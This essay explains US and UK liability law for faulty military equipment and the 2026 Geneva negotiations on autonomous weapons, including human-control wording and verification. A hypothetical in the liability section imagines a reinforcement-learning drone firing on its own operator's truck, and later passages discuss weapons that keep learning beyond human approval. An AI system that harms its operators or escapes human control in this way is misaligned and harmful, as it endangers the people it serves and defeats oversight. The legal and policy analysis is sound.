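Two of the Court's examples help in thinking about software. If an officer orders standard helicopters by model number, the government has no real interest in which way the hatch opens, so the maker gets no protection. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the maker can add a safety feature without breaking the contract, so a suit over the missing feature can go ahead.

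Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that the government's approval might be only a "rubber stamp" from an official who never noticed the defect. He also pointed out that the defence protects a company that overlooks an obvious fault, because a company has to warn only of defects it knows about. Scholars also disagree about the defence's legal basis, because Scalia relied on judge-made federal law, which he generally distrusted. Clark (2025), in *Boyle as Constitutional Preemption*, looks for a basis in the Constitution instead.

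Companies still win with this defence. Thomson Reuters (2012) summarises a 2011 case in which the defence defeated claims against the companies behind an Army helicopter that crashed in Afghanistan after bad weather shut down its engines.

### The families of Iran Air flight 655

In 1988 the USS Vincennes, which carried a computerised air defence system called Aegis, mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner. Relatives of some of the victims sued the government for negligence. They also sued the makers of Aegis, alleging that design defects had contributed to the mistake. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected both claims.

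The judges thought they could review military decisions, but the claim against the government failed because the Tort Claims Act has an exception for "combatant activities" in time of war, which the court applied to undeclared wars as well. The court reasoned that Congress did not want troops to hesitate in combat for fear of lawsuits. The court also saw little sense in compensating a few of a war's many innocent victims, or in punishing service members for trying to save their own lives. The exception therefore applied whether or not the crew had been careful.

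The makers had no such immunity of their own, but the court extended the exception to them. It held that in combat, neither the military nor its suppliers owe a duty of care to people against whom the military directs force. The crew had meant to shoot down that aircraft, though they had misidentified it.

This reasoning doesn't fit a drone operator, because no commander directs force at his own operator. The Ninth Circuit said that Aegis may have been meant partly to protect American servicemen. The worry about hesitation is also much weaker for a manufacturer, whose engineers have months to design a display that the crew must read in seconds.

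### What changed in 2026

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) makes lawsuits over faulty weapons easier to bring, though the case itself involved neither AI nor a faulty weapon. In 2016 a Taliban operative who worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor, set off a bomb at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan and badly injured an American soldier, Winston Hencely. The Army found Fluor primarily responsible because it had failed to supervise the man as its contract required. A lower court blocked Hencely's suit on the ground that Fluor was working under military command in a war.

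In April 2026 the Supreme Court voted six to three to revive the suit. It held that Boyle protects a contractor only if the government directed it to do the specific act the claimant complains of. The combat exception could at most block a suit over conduct that the military itself had decided on. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the ruling also overturns the tests several other appeals courts had used.

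The justices did not mention Koohi. Its result probably still holds where the military chose to fire at the person who died, but a manufacturer can no longer avoid liability just because the death happened in combat. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reports that contractors are likely to reconsider their prices and the risks they take. A veterans' organisation, VFW (2026), welcomed the decision.

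Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that Fluor would try to blame the military and would demand secret documents and testimony from commanders to do it. He added that Fluor might have to pay all of Hencely's compensation even if the military shared the blame, because Hencely can't sue the military. The second complaint is fair, though the problem comes as much from the government's immunity as from the new ruling.

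### British tanks without identification equipment

British soldiers have been able to sue the Ministry of Defence since 1987, when Parliament repealed a rule similar to Feres. In *Smith and others v The Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court decided how far that right extends to war. One group of claims concerned a friendly-fire accident near Basra in March 2003. A British tank commander was disorientated and didn't know that other British tanks were there. He saw hot spots through his thermal sights, took them for enemy soldiers near a bunker, and fired two shells. The hot spots were men on top of a British tank. Corporal Stephen Allbutt and another soldier died, and two more were seriously injured.

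Allbutt's widow and the two injured men blamed the ministry, not the tank commander. They argued that it should have fitted the tanks with devices for telling friend from foe and equipment that lets a crew see where it is and which way it is aiming. They also said the ministry had given soldiers too little training in recognising vehicles. The ministry relied on combat immunity, the rule that nobody is liable for negligence in active operations against an enemy.

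The court refused to extend combat immunity to decisions made long before the fighting, when there is "time to think things through". It voted four to three to let these claims go to trial, according to Solicitors Journal's *Soldiers' Iraq damages claims can go ahead, Supreme Court rules* (2013). It did not decide whether the ministry had been negligent. Hope (2013), who wrote the main judgment, later stressed in Parliament that the claims had not been directed at the people fighting.

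The judgment leaves the military wide discretion. Judges should be very slow to question commanders' decisions on the ground, and some purchasing decisions are political because they depend on how much a country spends on its forces. In a related claim over a soldier's death in a lightly armoured Land Rover, the court left the question of combat immunity to the trial judge, because local commanders might have made some of the decisions during operations.

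Parliament has since tightened the time limits. Under the Overseas Operations (Service Personnel and Veterans) Act 2021, courts can no longer extend the usual three-year limit for injury and death claims from overseas operations beyond six years. The period runs from the injury or from when the claimant learned the key facts. In 2016 the ministry proposed widening combat immunity by law and paying compensation without proof of fault, but the Act did neither.

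### A drone that kills its operator

Suppose an American company uses reinforcement learning to train a drone that attacks vehicles, and the drone fires at the truck its operator is controlling it from. Feres bars the operator's family from suing the Army, so they sue the company, which relies on Boyle as its defense.

Whether the Army approved "reasonably precise specifications" depends on the contract. If the contract specified only a result, such as recognising friendly vehicles in 99.9 per cent of encounters, the drone resembles the air conditioner in Boyle, because the company could have made a safer product without breaking the contract. It chose the training data, the rewards and how certain the drone must be before it fires. The company would also have a weak defence if the Army had bought a standard product, and a general-purpose language model might count as one.

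The defence is much stronger if Army engineers approved the scoring itself. Officials might knowingly choose a modest penalty for hitting friendly vehicles because a more cautious drone would miss too many enemies, and Boyle protects that kind of trade-off.

The case is harder if the Army tests the finished network and approves that exact version. The company could argue that no specification is more precise than a file that fixes every number in the network. But officials can't tell from those numbers how the drone will behave. If it tends to fire at snow-covered trucks and no test revealed this, no official considered it. The family seems to have the better argument, although a court might decide that thorough testing by the Army was enough.

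The company must also show that the drone conformed to the specifications. A single attack on a friendly vehicle would breach a specification that forbids all such attacks, but a single death is weak evidence of a breach if the specification allows one error in 1,000 encounters. A drone that just meets this standard has about a 9 per cent chance of making two or more errors in 500 encounters, but only about a 0.2 per cent chance of making four or more. The family would therefore need records from the whole fleet.

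The duty to warn has a worse gap. It removes a reason to hide bad results but gives companies no reason to look for them. If the company knew that the drone attacked its operator in 100 of a million simulated missions and didn't tell the Army, it loses its defence. But if it never included an operator in the simulations, it may have had nothing to report. The Army could close much of this gap by specifying the tests in the contract, because a company that skipped them would have departed from its instructions, as Fluor allegedly did.

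The outcome also depends on who dies and where:

| Victim | Can the family sue the government? | Can they sue the maker? |
|---|---|---|
| American operator, in training | no, because of Feres | yes, unless the maker meets Boyle's conditions |
| American operator, in battle | no, because of Feres | probably, if the fault was the maker's own |
| American civilian near a training range | yes, except over discretionary decisions | yes, unless the maker meets Boyle's conditions |
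| Foreign civilian, in battle abroad | no, because of the combat exception | not under Koohi, if the military meant to attack that target |
| British operator, in battle | yes, over earlier decisions on equipment and training | not at issue in Smith |

Koohi is harder to apply if the drone leaves its permitted area and attacks a bus. The military authorised the mission but not that attack, so the maker can't easily argue that the military directed force at the passengers. For a British operator, the strongest claim would be that the ministry had years to fit the truck with an identification device and didn't. A claim that the commander should not have launched the drone under fire would almost certainly fail.

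### The records a family would need

The family would need the contract, the Army's approvals and the company's test results, including the failures. They would also need the software version, the drone's camera images and the scores it gave the truck before it fired. The Army's investigation may matter most, since Hencely's case relied heavily on the Army's finding that Fluor had broken its instructions.

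Boyle's father also claimed that Sikorsky had badly repaired part of the helicopter's automatic flight control system. The appeals court rejected this claim because it found no adequate evidence that Sikorsky's work, rather than the Navy's, had caused the fault. The same problem would arise if a company trained a drone and the Army then retrained it on its own images. An expert with the saved camera images and both versions of the software could run each version on the same scene. If the company's original version would also have fired, the Army's retraining probably did not cause the fault.

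Secrecy could end the case before anyone applied that test. In 1987 Iraqi missiles hit the USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. The estate of one sailor sued the makers of the ship's Phalanx gun, claiming the gun was defective. The Navy invoked the state-secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence that would endanger national security. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit because it could not proceed without that evidence. The software and test results of a modern autonomous weapon would probably be at least as secret.

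### Who should pay

To illustrate Scalia's argument about prices, suppose faults in a fleet of 10,000 drones kill five operators and each claim costs the company $4 million. The company would have to add $2,000 to the price of each drone to cover the claims. That is trivial compared with the price of a jet, but it could be more than a small exploding drone costs.

However, the Army can also learn from the higher price which drone is safer. If a competitor's drones would kill only one operator, it has to add only $400, which gives the safer drone a $1,600 advantage. Immunity would remove that advantage. But if the Army itself insisted on the dangerous feature, every bidder would have to include it, and liability could not steer the Army towards a safer drone. The Supreme Court's distinction between the government's choices and the contractor's own therefore makes economic sense, though it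 leaves the families of soldiers who die because of the government's choices with only their military benefits.

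## The Geneva text on autonomous weapons

Courts usually deal with a faulty weapon under one country's law and only after it has hurt someone. Governments have discussed international rules in Geneva for more than ten years. In September 2026 they agreed on what such rules could contain, but in November they failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty.

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its five protocols restrict or ban particular types of weapon, and some countries want a sixth on autonomous ones. According to Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, by a former member of the American delegation, the parties set up a group of experts on the subject in 2016. The group works by consensus, so any state can block a sentence in the text.

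### Agreement in September

From 2024 to 2026, the group's task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", meaning provisions that countries could later put into either a treaty or a voluntary code. It had 30 days of formal meetings over the three years. Before 2024, the group had started again each year and lost much of its progress. During the second session of 2024, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a single draft, called the rolling text, and he kept revising it until the end.

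On Thursday 3 September he circulated a new version and told delegates that they had a day and a half left, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal* (2026). On Friday he proposed that they "stop the clock" and meet again in the evening. The group's official adoption date is Friday 4 September, but AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to Saturday, so the talks probably ran past midnight.

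Even Russia and the United States praised the result, which was easier because it is not binding. But Austria complained to a preparatory meeting the following week that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

### Which weapons the text covers

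The group argued for two years about the verbs in its characterisation of these weapons. It dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it in December, making the phrase "identify, select, and engage a target". Because the September report classifies systems by what they can do, new software alone can bring a remotely piloted drone under the text.

The December draft also allows for later changes to the characterisation and for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems". Countries with automatic missile defences have an interest in that clause because it could exempt those systems.

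### From "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment"

A majority of states wanted autonomous weapons to remain under "meaningful human control". The United States and others objected that the phrase means different things to different states. The December draft instead required "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a standard that depends on the situation, like the "appropriate levels" in the American directive. Later drafts stated explicitly that this standard did not imply constant direct control.

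United Nations transcripts show that in the final week the chair changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment", and that delegations argued about the change at length. In the old order "human" applies to both nouns, while the new order might allow software to supply the control. Israel welcomed the change because the old order could suggest that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. Pakistan objected that the new order could suggest that "a machine could control itself". Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged delegates to link "human" to both words.

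The adopted report uses the new order and, according to Italy, lets people exercise control "directly or indirectly". Sri Lanka had called "indirect" a legal loophole, because programming a mission beforehand could then count as control. That is true, but without the word the text would make little sense for air defence, where threats arrive within seconds, as Singapore pointed out. Norway and Ireland proposed a compromise that would require people to remain able to act on their judgements, including when circumstances change. Finland replied that every weapon has a point of no return. A drone that has lost its radio link passes that point much earlier than a missile fired at a nearby tank.

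*Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), by the law professor Aurel Sari, sets out the legal basis of the dispute. The duty of precaution applies to the particular thing under attack, and Sari divides the checking it requires into four tasks: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether the target is lawful, and confirming that the object in front of the weapon is that target. A commander can decide before launch that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, but nobody can confirm in advance that a vehicle the drone finds half an hour later is a launcher and not, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van.

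Sari concludes that the law must let the machine do part of the checking, since otherwise every autonomous weapon would be illegal. According to Sari, a recent ICRC position paper argues the opposite, that people cannot delegate legal decisions to machines and so must be satisfied, when they switch the weapon on, that every strike it might make will be lawful. The two views lead to similar results when the limits are very tight. In a stretch of sea that contains only enemy warships, a person can judge every possible strike beforehand. Nobody can do this in a town. Sari's safest option there is a weapon that breaks off whenever an attack would require a judgement it cannot make, which means it would often return without having attacked anything.

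### What the clauses would require of a learned weapon

The UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists four drafts before the final report, from December 2025 and from June, July and September 2026. The table starts with the December wording and adds what the chair and delegations later said about it.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of use | limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks | chair proposed deleting the number of attacks |
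| Changes made by the weapon | no significant change to its mission without a human | missing from the adopted report, according to France |
| Legal review | for new weapons, and again after significant changes | no agreement on review after changes |
| Testing | includes "realistic simulations" | technical details missing, according to France |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable | absent | added by June, still there on 3 September |
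| Manufacture and transfer | none for weapons that cannot be used lawfully, with narrow exceptions | chair removed it on 3 September |
| Accountability | investigations, training, understandable displays | chair shortened it on 3 September |

The December draft also prohibits using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. For a weapon that has learned its behaviour, meeting this requirement depends on how closely the tests resemble the battle. A strict reading would therefore forbid many first uses of such weapons in new conditions.

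Limits on the number of attacks are especially useful for weapons that rely on machine learning, because they limit the harm even from a fault nobody knows about. Suppose an automatic gun guards a road with enough ammunition for 40 attacks, and its software wrongly classifies every white van as an enemy vehicle. If the gun must stop after three attacks until an officer authorises more, it can hit at most three vans before someone checks. Without that limit it could hit 40, even if it stayed within its permitted area and hours. Norway called the limit "a very practical way" to keep a weapon in line with what its commanders intended. Denmark welcomed its deletion from the text, though the chair's wording still mentioned the overall scale of the operation. A drone that explodes can attack only once, so for such drones the limit matters only if it applies to a whole swarm.

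If engineers freeze a drone's software before each flight, the drone would easily meet the clause on changes, even if they retrain it every night. Belgium worried about a different case, in which the weapon proposes a change and someone at the manufacturer approves it. It wanted the approval to come from a person operating the system. Israel wanted to forbid only changes that would violate the law of war, but with a learned program it is hard to know which changes would. The clause was probably dropped in the last hours, since on Friday afternoon Türkiye was still explaining how it understood the limits on mission parameters. This is a serious loss, because no other clause in the December draft dealt directly with a weapon that keeps learning in battle.

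The lack of a review after changes has a similar effect, because the army may no longer use the program that lawyers approved. The United States said the group needed more time to work out when and how states should review modified weapons. States can still conduct these reviews on their own, and some already have to.

The December draft also asks states to reduce bias in training data and automation bias in operators, and to train staff in what a weapon can and cannot do. For a weapon that uses machine learning, that training has to cover the conditions missing from the tests, because an operator who knows only the weapon's average accuracy won't know when to distrust it. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation asked the chair to restore the word "realistic" before "simulations". Without that word, a simulation with clean vehicles and no decoys would satisfy the clause.

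The June draft, as Sari quotes it, required the weapon's main functions to be adequately "predictable, reliable, traceable, and explainable". On 3 September the chair kept these terms and added an explanation, because some delegations said that the law of war did not define them. In his summary of the adopted report a week later, he mentioned only that people must be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. But France did not include the four terms in its list of what was missing, so it is unclear from these accounts whether the adopted report includes them.

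The text's terms would require different things of a learned weapon. Engineers can support "predictable" and "reliable" with test results, though only for conditions like those in the tests. To make a weapon traceable, an army has to save the software version, the orders and the sensor data, which is ordinary engineering if the records survive. "Explainable" is the hardest to meet, because a network's choice comes from millions of numbers that no one can read as reasons. Engineers can often show which part of an image most affected the result, but that is far from explaining why the weapon attacked a bus. The word "adequately" leaves each state to decide how much explanation is enough.

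### The November conference

The review conference ended on Saturday 21 November, when negotiators announced a deal at 4.30 in the morning. Under the deal, the experts will "elaborate" an instrument and report back in 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN talks fail to agree rules for ‘killer robots’*. States will decide only at the end whether the result is a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to Jurist, a legal news site. They have therefore committed to work on a text but not to be bound by it. Because the group still works by consensus, one state can block a treaty again in 2028.

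Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. The other countries continued the talks informally to get round the veto. Those that wanted binding rules softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward". That description is fair if the alternative was another round of open-ended discussion, but armies will have two more years to field autonomous weapons before the experts report.

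Supporters of a treaty could pursue one in other ways. Just Security points out that the convention requires a conference on a new protocol if a majority of its 128 parties, or 65, agree to one. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, counted 66 parties in August that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. But being ready to negotiate in principle is not the same as formally requesting a conference, and a conference could still end without agreement. The same states could also negotiate elsewhere without the consensus rule. They would probably get a stronger treaty, but without the countries that build most of the weapons, just as the United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 ban on landmines.

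### Whether existing law is enough

Much of the disagreement is about whether the law of war already covers these weapons, including who is accountable when they go wrong. In March, the chair said some states wanted new rules to close "supposed accountability gaps", ThePrint reports.

Russia thinks existing law is enough. It told the September meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. On this view, a commander who misuses an autonomous weapon is accountable under the same rules as one who misuses a gun.

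The United States also relies on existing law but wants to spell out how it applies. In November it proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. It argued that people apply the rules on attacks through a responsible chain of human command, so responsibility stays where it is now. It proposed some demanding wording, including measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an attack, but only "to the extent feasible", so these measures would usually not apply to a jammed drone.

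Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that want a binding protocol. They argue that the people who wrote existing law did not have automated targeting in mind. Panama said that without human control it is hard to determine who is legally responsible for a war crime, so these states consider accountability unsettled. In November, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Its August count used a stricter test, so comparing the two counts doesn't show how fast support grew.

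France and Germany took positions between these groups. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and voluntary parts. It seems to regard the principle of accountability as settled, but listed its practical implementation among the matters that experts still have to work out. Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol, a position on the form of the rules that leaves the question of accountability open.

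China said that human control should be the core of the text and that control includes judgement. But it objected to wording that limits where and for how long a weapon may operate, called "responsible" a subjective term, and said that countries' legal obligations are internal affairs. China thus accepts that people are responsible but rejects a common standard for judging them. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* criticises China's position as opaque and argues that this leaves serious doubts about whether existing rules can restrain weapons that weaken human oversight.

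The ICRC thinks existing law already requires people to control the effects of their weapons, and so makes them answerable for those effects. But it doesn't think this protects people enough in practice. It still wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons aimed at people and restricts the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of hitting civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The July draft contained neither the ban nor the restriction.

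American and Chinese leaders also discussed the subject at a meeting in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI..." (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. According to Catherine Thorbecke's "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026), China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The two versions differ because an officer who only switches a weapon on is involved in the decision but may have very little control afterwards. Without a written agreement, neither government can hold the other to either version.

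### Why inspectors can't see autonomy

Treaty verification means checking that states keep an agreement. A limit on missile silos is fairly easy to check because silos are large, stay in one place and show up on satellite images. A limit on drones that select their own targets is harder to check because that ability depends on software, and a drone that waits for approval can have the same airframe, camera and radio as one that doesn't. Hardware still provides a little evidence. A drone without an antenna, like the Molniyas found in Zaporizhzhia, can't receive a veto in flight, but the presence of an antenna doesn't prove that anyone will be asked to approve a strike.

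Inspectors could try to examine the software itself. Suppose that one drone in ten in a large fleet carries a forbidden targeting program, and inspectors copy the software of 22 drones chosen at random. Their chance of finding at least one forbidden program is

1 − 0.9²² ≈ 90%

if they can recognise it. That is a good inspection, but the army could install the program on the whole fleet the next morning. Recognising it would also be difficult, because much of the same code steers a drone to a target that an operator has marked.

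The chair's reading of the characterisation helps in one respect, because inspectors would have to prove only what a drone could do, not how an army used it. But almost any drone with a camera and a good computer could gain the relevant ability through a software update.

The December draft provides for no inspections and no international body to conduct them. It encourages states to voluntarily share how they conduct legal reviews, with allowances for national security and trade secrets. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye went further and stated for the record that nothing in the final report requires states to share source code or training data.

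### Logs, declarations, inspections and reviews

States could agree to log what they load onto each weapon before launch and who approves its use. To make later edits detectable, they could deposit a digital fingerprint of each log with an international body. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. The body would learn nothing about the mission unless the state later disclosed the log. But a state might refuse to disclose it, or never log an embarrassing mission. The fingerprint also can't prove that the weapon carried the software named in the log.

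A state would reveal less by declaring its testing procedures. It might announce that it tests every targeting program against decoys, in smoke and under jamming, without publishing the results. The United States and India favour voluntary exchanges of practice, which could include such declarations. However, an enemy could look for conditions missing from the list, and outsiders could not tell whether the state had run the tests.

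In incident inspections, outside experts would examine the wreckage, data and orders after a suspected unlawful attack. This would focus inspection on the cases that matter most. The Ukrainian investigation in Zaporizhzhia shows how much a surviving computer can reveal. But the explosion often destroys the computer, and the state that launched the weapon holds most of the other evidence. Many states would also resist such inspections. When the chair shortened the accountability clauses in September, he said the new wording avoided "interfering in internal matters".

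National reviews are the easiest to agree on, because each state examines its own weapons and many states already have a legal duty to do so. The obvious objection is that each state judges itself in secret.

The most practical arrangement might combine national reviews with fingerprints. Each state would deposit a fingerprint of every software version its lawyers had approved. It would not have to hand over any code, which would meet Türkiye's condition on source code. If investigators later recovered a drone whose software matched none of the fingerprints, they would have strong evidence that the army had used an unreviewed version, and the state would have to explain the difference. The arrangement would work only if the drone's memory survived in readable form, and it would not show whether the approved version was any good.
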